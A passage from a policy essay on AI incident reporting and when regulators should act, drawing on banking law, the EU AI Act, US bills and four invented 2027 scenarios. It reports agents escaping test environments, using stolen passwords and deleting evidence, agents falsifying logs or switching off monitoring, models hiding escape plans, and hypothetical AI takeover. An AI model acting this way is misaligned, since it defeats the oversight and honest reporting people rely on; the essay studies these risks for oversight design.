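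Mengesha and colleagues recommend that questions about exposure specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. An agency might ask a frontier developer, "Of this quarter's test runs in which agents had no permission to go online, in how many did an agent reach the internet?" If the count rises from 5 in 100,000 runs to 8 in 160,000, the rate hasn't changed. The agency could run the cumulative sum test on the rate and the total separately, because a steady rate still means more danger when companies run far more agents.

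Exposure is much harder to count when people cause harm deliberately. Criminals don't declare how often they use AI, and most failed attacks go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They consider such a result useful because it identifies the data governments need to collect.

The share of incidents that companies report is the hardest of the three factors to measure, because unreported incidents don't appear in the reports. Inspectors can estimate it with unannounced checks. Suppose a company carries out a million test runs and reports 100 incidents. Inspectors choose 1% of the runs at random, read the logs and find 4 incidents, which suggests about 400 in total and a reporting rate of 25%. Because four is a small number, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000. Checking 10% of the runs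 and finding 40 would narrow the range to roughly 290 to 540. The checks should be unannounced because a company that knew the date could monitor its agents more carefully that week. They also work only if the logs are accurate, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs.

Epidemiologists also estimate totals by comparing two incomplete lists. If a company reports 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the company reported 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. The method assumes that the lists are independent. Two databases that both rely on news stories will overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. Lemieux and Abouzeid decline to estimate how often agents misbehave from the public record of 2026 because that record depends largely on what companies disclose.

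### Warning signs of a tipping point

Some systems seem to change little for a long time and then change abruptly, as when a clear lake turns murky. In theory, a system close to such a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should swing more widely and each should be more like the one before. In an experiment published in 2011, ecologists detected signs like these in a Wisconsin lake more than a year before its food web had completely changed. A similar warning from AI incident reports would be very useful.

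Repeated reports may well not show warning signs in time, because a large random shock can push a system past its tipping point before the signs appear. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) show this in a mathematical model of people losing skills as they delegate work to AI. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their skills while AI is less than 80% as capable as a human expert, but only about 16% once it is 90% as capable. Without random fluctuations, the model keeps a stable state with full human skill until AI matches the expert, but the fluctuations tip the simulated population earlier. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are a poor guide to when a real collapse might occur.

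The signs can also appear when no tipping point is near, because the disturbances have grown or companies have started reporting incidents in bursts. Telling these cases apart takes dozens of regular measurements, but quarterly reports provide only four a year.

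## Deciding when to act: fixed rules or official discretion

Even an accurate count of incidents is no use if nobody has the power to respond. Lawmakers can grant that power through fixed rules or regulatory discretion. A fixed rule requires officials to take a specified action once a certain condition is met. Discretion lets officials act on their judgment of the evidence, without any such condition.

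### What each approach needs

Companies can plan for a fixed rule because they know beforehand what will happen and when. A rule also shields officials from lobbying, since companies have little reason to press someone who has no choice, although they can still lobby the people who write it. But whoever writes the rule has to know where the danger begins, and for AI nobody does. A law that halted development at a time horizon of 100 hours would act too late if the danger began at 40 hours.

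Officials with discretion can act without a danger point defined in advance. An official who noticed that AI agents at five companies had used the same trick to switch off their monitoring could order all five to investigate, even if no legislator had thought of that trick. But the official could also do nothing, go easy on a favoured company or punish one that has annoyed the government. A company can also challenge an official's judgment in court more easily than a clear rule, so officials may hold back until they have evidence that would satisfy a judge.

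### Why officials tend to wait

Suppose the reports on one company suggest a 2% chance each month that its agents will cause $50 billion in damage. A one-month pause to repair its monitoring would cost $500 million and remove the danger. The expected damage is $1 billion a month, so the pause would be worth its cost within the first month.

The official who must order the pause has different incentives. The $500 million loss is certain, and the company, its customers and perhaps the president will blame her for it. If the pause prevents a disaster, she can't prove that one would have happened. If she waits, there is a 98% chance that no disaster will happen that month, and she can make the same choice again the next month. If she keeps waiting for two years, the chance that the disaster will have happened by then is about 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴).

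Waiting to act makes sense when people can repair the harm and better evidence will arrive soon. But when a danger grows gradually, an official can always expect next month's report to be clearer than this month's, and so justify waiting indefinitely.

Politics adds to the delay. The economists Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s and found that governments were much less likely to take over or close a failing bank just before an election than after one. Better bank health before elections is unlikely to explain the difference.

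Giving more people the power to act doesn't necessarily help, because each may leave the decision to someone else. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a man who became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although anyone could have pressed the marked button beside them.

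### Forbearance and the banking law of 1991

Bank supervisors have long experience of this problem. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, were insolvent or close to it. Regulators relaxed their capital requirements and let many stay open, hoping they would recover, a policy known as forbearance. Some owners then made risky investments with insured deposits because they had little of their own money left to lose. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

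Lincoln Savings, a Californian savings and loan association, shows how favouritism can cause delay. In April 1987, five senators who had received donations from its owner, Charles Keating, met regulators to discuss their treatment of Lincoln. A month later, examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government seize it, but officials in Washington took the case away from them and didn't act until April 1989. Lincoln's failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion.

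In 1991, Congress replaced much of this discretion with mandatory steps. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act sorts banks into five classes by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they agree on another course and document why it would be better.

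Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had responded to the law by raising their capital ratios without taking offsetting risks. But the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2011 that the mandatory steps had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis. Capital falls only after loans have gone bad, so many banks were beyond rescue by the time the rule applied. Examiners had generally spotted the problems well before that, when they could still choose how to respond, but they had not consistently taken enforcement action.

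Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 in much the same way. The bank counted as well capitalised shortly before its collapse, so no mandatory step applied. Its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had delayed action to gather more evidence even though the weaknesses were clear and growing.

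AI has no equivalent of insolvency, a point that accountants can measure and that everyone agrees is too late to start acting. A legislature that copied the 1991 law for AI would have to choose its thresholds with much less knowledge. It could also repeat the mistake of relying on a late indicator. Deaths and property damage, which SB 53 uses to define most reportable incidents, are at least as late a sign of danger as a bank's loss of capital.

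### A number with room for judgment

The countercyclical capital buffer, which international regulators agreed on in 2010, combines a number with discretion. It requires banks to hold more capital when lending is booming, so that they can absorb losses later. The guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far total lending, as a percentage of the economy, has risen above its long-term trend. The recommended buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. Between those points:

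buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points, for example, gives a buffer of 1.25%. Officials don't have to follow the guide, but they should explain their decisions, which makes it harder for them to ignore a warning quietly.

Many countries still waited to use the buffer. The Federal Reserve left its buffer at zero throughout the long expansion before the 2020 pandemic. The Bank of England announced a 0.5% buffer in March 2016 but cancelled it that July, after the Brexit vote and before the buffer took effect. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found in 2020 that countries were more likely to use the buffer if they had a financial stability committee with strong powers and few member agencies. This suggests that officials find it easier to wait when their powers are weak or responsibility is split among many agencies.

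Several central banks have since decided to require banks to hold a positive countercyclical capital buffer even in normal times, partly because officials may recognise a build-up of risk too late. The Bank of England's normal level is 2%. In effect, part of the response to danger has become a standing duty, which protects the public even if officials miss the signs. An AI regulator could similarly require strong monitoring at all times and use its discretion only to demand more.

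### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act separates the job of warning about risks from the job of deciding whether to act. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

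The European Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion based on 2024 revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

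The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion, so it can raise an alert before anyone is hurt. But Article 90 allows the Commission to respond without requiring it to, and sets no deadline, so the Commission has plenty of room to delay. An alert also concerns a particular model, so scientists worried about a pattern across twenty models might find it hard to say which of them posed the "concrete" risk.

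### The withdrawal and return of Mythos

The American government has acted much faster, under powers it has barely explained. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 added classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

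Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

Officials cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a classifier to block the method, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

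In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) treat approval before release as the administration's current approach, even though the president's June order declined to authorise it. Companies have no clear way to appeal. The Commerce Department has not published its directive or stated the legal basis for it. If the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Anthropic would have had little recourse, because that law exempts most export decisions from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. Congressman Ted Lieu wants an explicit shutdown power, and his office complains that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

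This episode shows that discretion doesn't always lead to delay, but officials had a demonstrated flaw in a model that millions of people could suddenly use. Gradual dangers rarely produce such specific evidence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the White House had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. That one model's striking abilities did more to change officials' minds than the rising trend in AI hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute had published in December.

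### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November, California published recommendations that would give the state powers it has never had over AI developers. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California, they would let the state:

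- order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, using containment procedures that companies would have to prepare and have verified;
- set baseline safety standards and require independent testing;
- cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The Legislature would still have to settle who gives a shutdown order, what counts as an emergency and how quickly a company can appeal. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill.

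A shutdown power is useful only if someone can carry out the order. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop would have been possible, cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it. The classifications depend on the models' judgment, but they suggest that new legal powers may matter most for diffuse social harms, while stopping runaway agents first requires better engineering.

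However, diffuse harms seldom create an emergency. The baseline standards would be more useful against them because they would always apply, as would the cap if the state could find something to measure. Anthropic and METR nearly agreed on the evidence about AI's effect on Anthropic's research, but disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. A legal cap on how much AI speeds up research would lead to lawsuits over such small differences. Officials could more easily check compliance with a rule that a person must approve each training run, but busy staff might approve runs they didn't understand.

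### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how the bills differ.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
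| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
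| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | Government can limit the growth of capabilities |

The MONITOR Act would require the government to approve each release, so an official's tendency to wait would hold models back. Under a power to block releases, the same tendency would let them through. The drawback of requiring approval is excessive caution. Economists have long criticized drug regulators for this, because regulators get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Approval at release also comes too late to address the dangers of using a model internally before then.

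The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The July version already let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it let developers decide whether to release a seriously threatening model. The group also expected the private market for checking companies' safety work to take years to set up. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defined catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, including the words "single incident". If the final bill tied its blocking power to that definition, the power would have the same gap as SB 53.

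The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in addressing danger that builds gradually. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limiting the rate of growth has a great advantage over a fixed capability threshold, because officials don't need to know which level of capability is dangerous. But they still need a reliable measure of growth, and models keep becoming too capable for existing tests to measure.

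The bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors say the emergency power is limited to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and they promise due process. During those 18 months, the government could respond to a sudden danger but would lack most of the powers it needs to address one that develops slowly.

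Under any of the three, a company could normally ask a federal court to set aside an order as arbitrary, unless Congress provided another route. Staffing is a bigger practical limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new private market could.

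Other proposals are narrower or less settled. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

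### Designs between a rule and a free hand

Lawmakers can also fix parts of the process in advance, perhaps starting with what companies must report, and leave the final judgment to officials. Arnold and Llerena argue for giving an agency narrow rulemaking authority so it can refine reporting duties as it learns which events matter. California already lets agencies adopt emergency regulations that take effect within weeks and normally expire after 180 days. If the Office of Emergency Services had held this authority over incident reports, it could have acted within a month or two of the Hugging Face break-in to require companies to report agents that reach external systems. Arnold and Llerena would add investigative powers, because officials often don't know which details they need until something serious has happened.

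A second design automatically starts a review when reports accumulate. The cumulative sum test could trigger the review, and its limit could be low because an alarm would only open an inquiry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a similar system since 2000. It grades each plant's indicators and inspection findings by colour, and a published matrix determines how closely it must inspect the plant next. Several minor findings in the same area can lead to a larger inspection even if none would do so alone. But the system can't account for problems that nobody has recognised, so the Davis-Besse plant had good grades while its reactor lid corroded.

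Lawmakers could also require officials to answer a warning publicly within a set time. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the US Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to accept it or give reasons for refusing. Waiting is riskier for an official who must sign a refusal. A 30-day deadline for AI warnings would have required an answer to METR's November assessment of Anthropic by 5 December. But officials can answer a warning and still do little. The safety board first urged automatic train control in 1970, and Congress didn't require it until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

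Acting on weak evidence does less harm when the action is temporary. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days without a hearing, which gives it time to investigate. An AI regulator might similarly order a two-week halt to one kind of internal use. Such powers need a limit on renewal. The commission once used repeated suspensions to stop trading in a company's shares for more than a year, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same grounds. A strict limit like this would suit sudden dangers better than gradual ones, since the grounds for concern about a slow trend may hardly change between renewals. The regulator would therefore have to use the halt to gather evidence for a longer order.

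### The case against broad discretion

AI companies want to know in advance what could stop a product they have spent billions on. After the Mythos order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own draft bill, which leaked in October, would leave officials very little discretion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

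Other critics of government power also distrust fixed rules. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. He wants competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This would keep many judgments away from politicians but give them to private firms that compete for business.

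Civil-liberties lawyers have a different objection, which they developed against earlier export controls on software. In the 1990s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what people could publish. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Courts haven't settled how far that protection covers AI models. The Mythos order also discriminated by nationality, and the people it excluded had no chance to see or answer the government's evidence.

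Supporters of stronger powers reply that if officials don't have discretion over these decisions, company executives do, as when OpenAI alone decided what its safety framework required for Astra. ARI and its partners want the government to set the standards because they think technology companies can't be trusted to write their own rules. The government can also intervene without a dedicated power. In June, officials used an export law, with less explanation and weaker review than a good AI statute would require.

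The critics are right that secret, open-ended orders invite abuse. Congress could address much of this concern by requiring published reasons, a prompt hearing before a judge and an expiry date. Anthropic's draft deals with abuse by narrowing the dangers that officials may consider. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" is the biggest problem for dangers that build gradually, because officials could not block anything until the build-up was nearly over.

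## What standing oversight would catch and miss when danger builds gradually

Four invented cases, all set in 2027, test the six steps from an event to a response. The danger builds slowly in three cases and arrives between one report and the next in the other.

### Agents that grow bolder with each model

A large frontier developer tests three new models in a year, running each 100,000 times. In January, agents try twice to leave their test environment and fail. The summer model's agents try ten times and sometimes reach the internet. In December, agents make 50 attempts, and a few use stolen passwords on other companies' servers and delete the evidence. Nobody is hurt and the losses are small.

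The company can notice all this because it keeps logs, but California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may not cover any of it. European law may not help much either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that "serious harm to property" appears to mean damage to physical objects, at least in the rules for AI systems, a reading that would exclude even the Hugging Face break-in.

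The most likely signal is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which goes to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A covered employee could also warn the attorney general. A duty to report near misses would be more reliable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, which would cover every agent that reached the internet.

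The count could also fall while the danger grows. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. If the company trained its summer model not to show signs of planning an escape, the December count might drop because the agents had become better at hiding their plans. Officials therefore need to know both how many attempts the company saw and what it changed in training.

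A fixed trigger based on capability might never fire, because a model can misbehave more often without becoming much more skilled. A trigger based on behaviour would work better. If the company had been required to stop testing whenever an agent reached an outside system without permission, it would have stopped in the summer.

### Research that staff no longer follow

In January, AI models propose 30% of a laboratory's experiments, and staff can explain why 90% of the successful changes to its training methods worked. By December, the models propose 95% of the experiments, and staff can explain only 20% of the successful changes. No agent has broken a rule, and the laboratory's products have improved. But its models now help train their successors, so a flaw could pass from one model to the next without anyone understanding it.

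Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests watching for evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. That is sensible, but this laboratory could deny that this was happening, because a person still signs off on every training run.

The people who should notice the problem may also be losing the skill to do so. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they went back to working without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 21% lower. Judging an experiment is a very different skill, but a laboratory could test for a similar decline by planting errors in AI-written research plans and counting how many its staff catch. An outsider could easily understand a fall from 80% to 30% in the share caught, but the state laws don't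 require any such test.

The company's summaries to Cal OES should mention this trend if the company has assessed it, and so should any periodic risk report it publishes. Covered employees could also raise it, most usefully early in the year, while they still understand the work well enough to explain what is changing. Officials would then have to recognise a danger in what looks like a very successful year, and they would be strongly inclined to wait.

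A fixed trigger on the speed of research would measure the wrong thing, because a laboratory working 1.5 times as fast could understand very little of what it did, while another could work three times as fast and understand everything.

### Decisions handed to AI across the economy

Danger might also build up while no developer has anything to report. Banks let AI decide who gets a loan, companies let it choose suppliers and staff, and ministries let it draft regulations. Each change saves money, and each model does what its user asked.

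In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how danger from AI could build gradually. He starts from the difference between what is easy to measure and what matters. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, for example by discouraging complaints. AI makes it much easier to pursue the measurable goal, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the figures. In his scenario, people at first notice the difference and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complex to correct without the help of AI that is also pursuing measurable goals. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

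He also describes a more violent ending. Some AI systems might come to seek influence and behave well while that helps them gain it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many could stop cooperating at the same time, by which point people would depend on them too heavily to recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. The paper compares this with states that live off oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

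One institution may be unable to make up for another's failure. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they rely on it even though it no longer needs them. The economy could grow quickly throughout, hiding the change.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such theories include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse the process. People organise, resist and vote for change, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or inevitable, but less reason to expect a good outcome. Christiano expected popular demands for reform but thought they would be poorly directed, and that countries which held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

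*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event, so people other than the developers have to do much of the work of managing it. California's law, however, puts its duties on developers. A release report could accurately describe a safe model without including any information about what millions of users had stopped doing for themselves.

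Only trend surveillance would produce much of a signal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. National statistics offices could collect some of this data, but no agency has a duty to combine it or act on it. A fixed trigger would need a danger point, and Kulveit and colleagues list where such tipping points lie as an open research question. If AI produced 30% of GDP, officials couldn't tell from that alone whether people were losing control or simply enjoying cheaper services.

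A standing duty on the organisations that use AI might achieve more. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more of their skill than people in the baseline case. This is only a model, but a rule requiring such practice would work without anyone first detecting a danger. American aviation regulators have taken a milder approach since 2013, encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Practice would preserve people's skills but not necessarily their bargaining power.

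### A jump between two reports

A company's summary dated 31 March accurately states that its new model fails all the hardest hacking tests. On 10 April, an improved training method lets the model pass most of them. The next summary is not due until 30 June, 81 days later.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a simple mathematical account of such jumps. Some property of an AI system, α, varies at random near a critical value, α_c. Below that value the loss, Y, is zero, and above it the system jumps to a new state in which the loss can be enormous. For a very large loss y:

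Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

Perrier assumes that the margin η(y) shrinks towards zero as y grows, so the chance of an extreme loss is close to the chance of crossing the critical value at all. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Perrier leaves open what α would be in practice. It could be computing power or an AI system's degree of autonomy. But Perrier's model illustrates a weakness of incident reports. Losses are zero until the system crosses the critical value, so a company with no incidents to report could have a system very close to it.

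Fixed triggers have a clear advantage here. If the company tests its models during training and has promised to pause at this level of ability, its staff can stop within a day or two, much as OpenAI did with Astra. Standing duties help by making the company write down its triggers and test for them, but a quarterly report on its own helps very little. A law could also require an extra report within 72 hours whenever a test score has risen by more than a set amount since the last report, though that would be a fixed trigger too.

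### The four cases compared

| Step | Bolder agents | Research staff can't follow | Decisions handed to AI | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens | Many small events | A gradual change in one company | A gradual change in thousands of organisations | One model improves abruptly |
| Someone notices | Likely, from logs | Likely at first, less so later | Partly, from public statistics | Likely if the company tests during training |
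| Someone reports it | In quarterly summaries, or a covered employee does | In quarterly summaries or risk reports, or a covered employee does | Researchers might, but developers have no duty to | In the next quarterly summary |
| Someone with authority reads it | Cal OES or the attorney general | Cal OES or the attorney general | Possibly a ministry, but none has to | Cal OES, up to three months late |
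| Someone puts the reports together | Only if officials compare summaries | Only if officials compare summaries | Nobody has this job | Hardly necessary |
| Someone acts | Possible, but state powers are weak | Unlikely while results are good | Unlikely | The company, if its framework requires it |
| Effect of a fixed trigger | Stops testing if it covers behaviour | May fire too early or too late | None, because nobody knows the danger point | Prompt pause if the tests are good |

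Standing duties on developers work best when one company holds the evidence and there is time to report it. Both conditions hold for the bolder agents and, for a while, for the automated research. When thousands of organisations each hold a small piece of the evidence, duties on developers cover almost none of it. In the sudden jump, the company has all the evidence, but officials get it too late.

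### What the reports are for

These results matter less if Yudkowsky is right that lessons from today's models transfer poorly to much stronger ones. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a regulator who knows only Newton's physics and must decide whether to approve a spacecraft designed to travel near the speed of light. Almost all the evidence supports the spacecraft's engineers. One of the few warnings is a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would know to refuse. This is a serious problem for oversight that relies on reports, because the one fact that mattered could be a strange measurement deep in a risk report full of good results.

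Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI now. *Lawfare*'s review of their book calls their central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions, such as how hard alignment is and what happens before the first superhuman system. Even if they are right, reports could help win support for a halt. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that weak rules do little to prevent misalignment directly but can make a frightening event more visible, which might lead governments to pause AI. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that such an event might happen if an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over tried anyway because it expected stronger AIs to replace it.

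Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are much more optimistic about learning from mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations require a system to perform reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to hurry would never be trusted to run a factory. They believe that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems will help however AI develops.

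The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because nobody had trusted those agents with access to real systems and they took it during a test. But the damage was limited, and OpenAI then strengthened its monitoring, which is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Failures are easiest to correct when people can find their cause. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that after a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. They argue that AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it. If so, developers may learn less from many incident reports than from a few thorough investigations.

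Makrehchi would combine the two approaches, governing ordinary uses of AI through standards, audits and liability, and adding capability thresholds, staged release and kill switches for extreme ones. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends reporting and transparency rules to build governments' capacity to regulate without hindering innovation much. A comment on the Alignment Forum, *Best practices already exist*, adds that measures such as incident reporting are also how people would discover that existing precautions weren't enough.

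The four cases favour combining standing duties with triggers. Standing duties supply the evidence lawmakers need to choose sensible triggers, and triggers force a response that officials might otherwise put off. The combination is still poorly suited to the gradual loss of influence across the economy, which neither tool is designed to address. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a well-chosen trigger helps only if it stops development before the first critical try.

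### When warnings become routine

People who receive a steady flow of warnings may learn to ignore them. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster is the best-known example, and it is troubling because NASA's reporting system was working. Engineers recorded the damage to the booster seals, and managers discussed it in formal reviews before later launches. On one flight, hot gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail. NASA staff took this as a "safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all.

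NASA later made a similar mistake. Pieces of insulating foam had hit the space shuttle on many flights, and staff had come to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died.

The public can also become used to warnings. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early. Others correctly dismiss it, then struggle to take it seriously once the technology has advanced enough to justify it. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient.

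Repetition can also make people take a concern more seriously. Fortune (2026) notes that the idea of AI causing human extinction was largely absent from the US Senate when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. By September 2026, senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were discussing it. This came soon after a summer of real break-ins, so repeated warnings may not be the only cause. Even as public concern grows, a company's staff can still get used to what they see every day.

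A reporting form could partly address Feynman's objection by requiring companies to state how often an event should have happened, as well as whether it was worse than last time. For agents breaking into other companies' systems, the answer is always zero, however common the break-ins have become. The form could also require a named executive to sign each decision to carry on and state how many times the company had already accepted the same problem. Having to write down a high number may make the executive hesitate.

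### Developers outside the system

California can't easily enforce its law against a company with no staff or property in the United States. And a developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download, can't see what people do with copies of its model on their own computers, even if it obeys every reporting rule. If the bolder agents ran on such copies, there might be no central logs to check.

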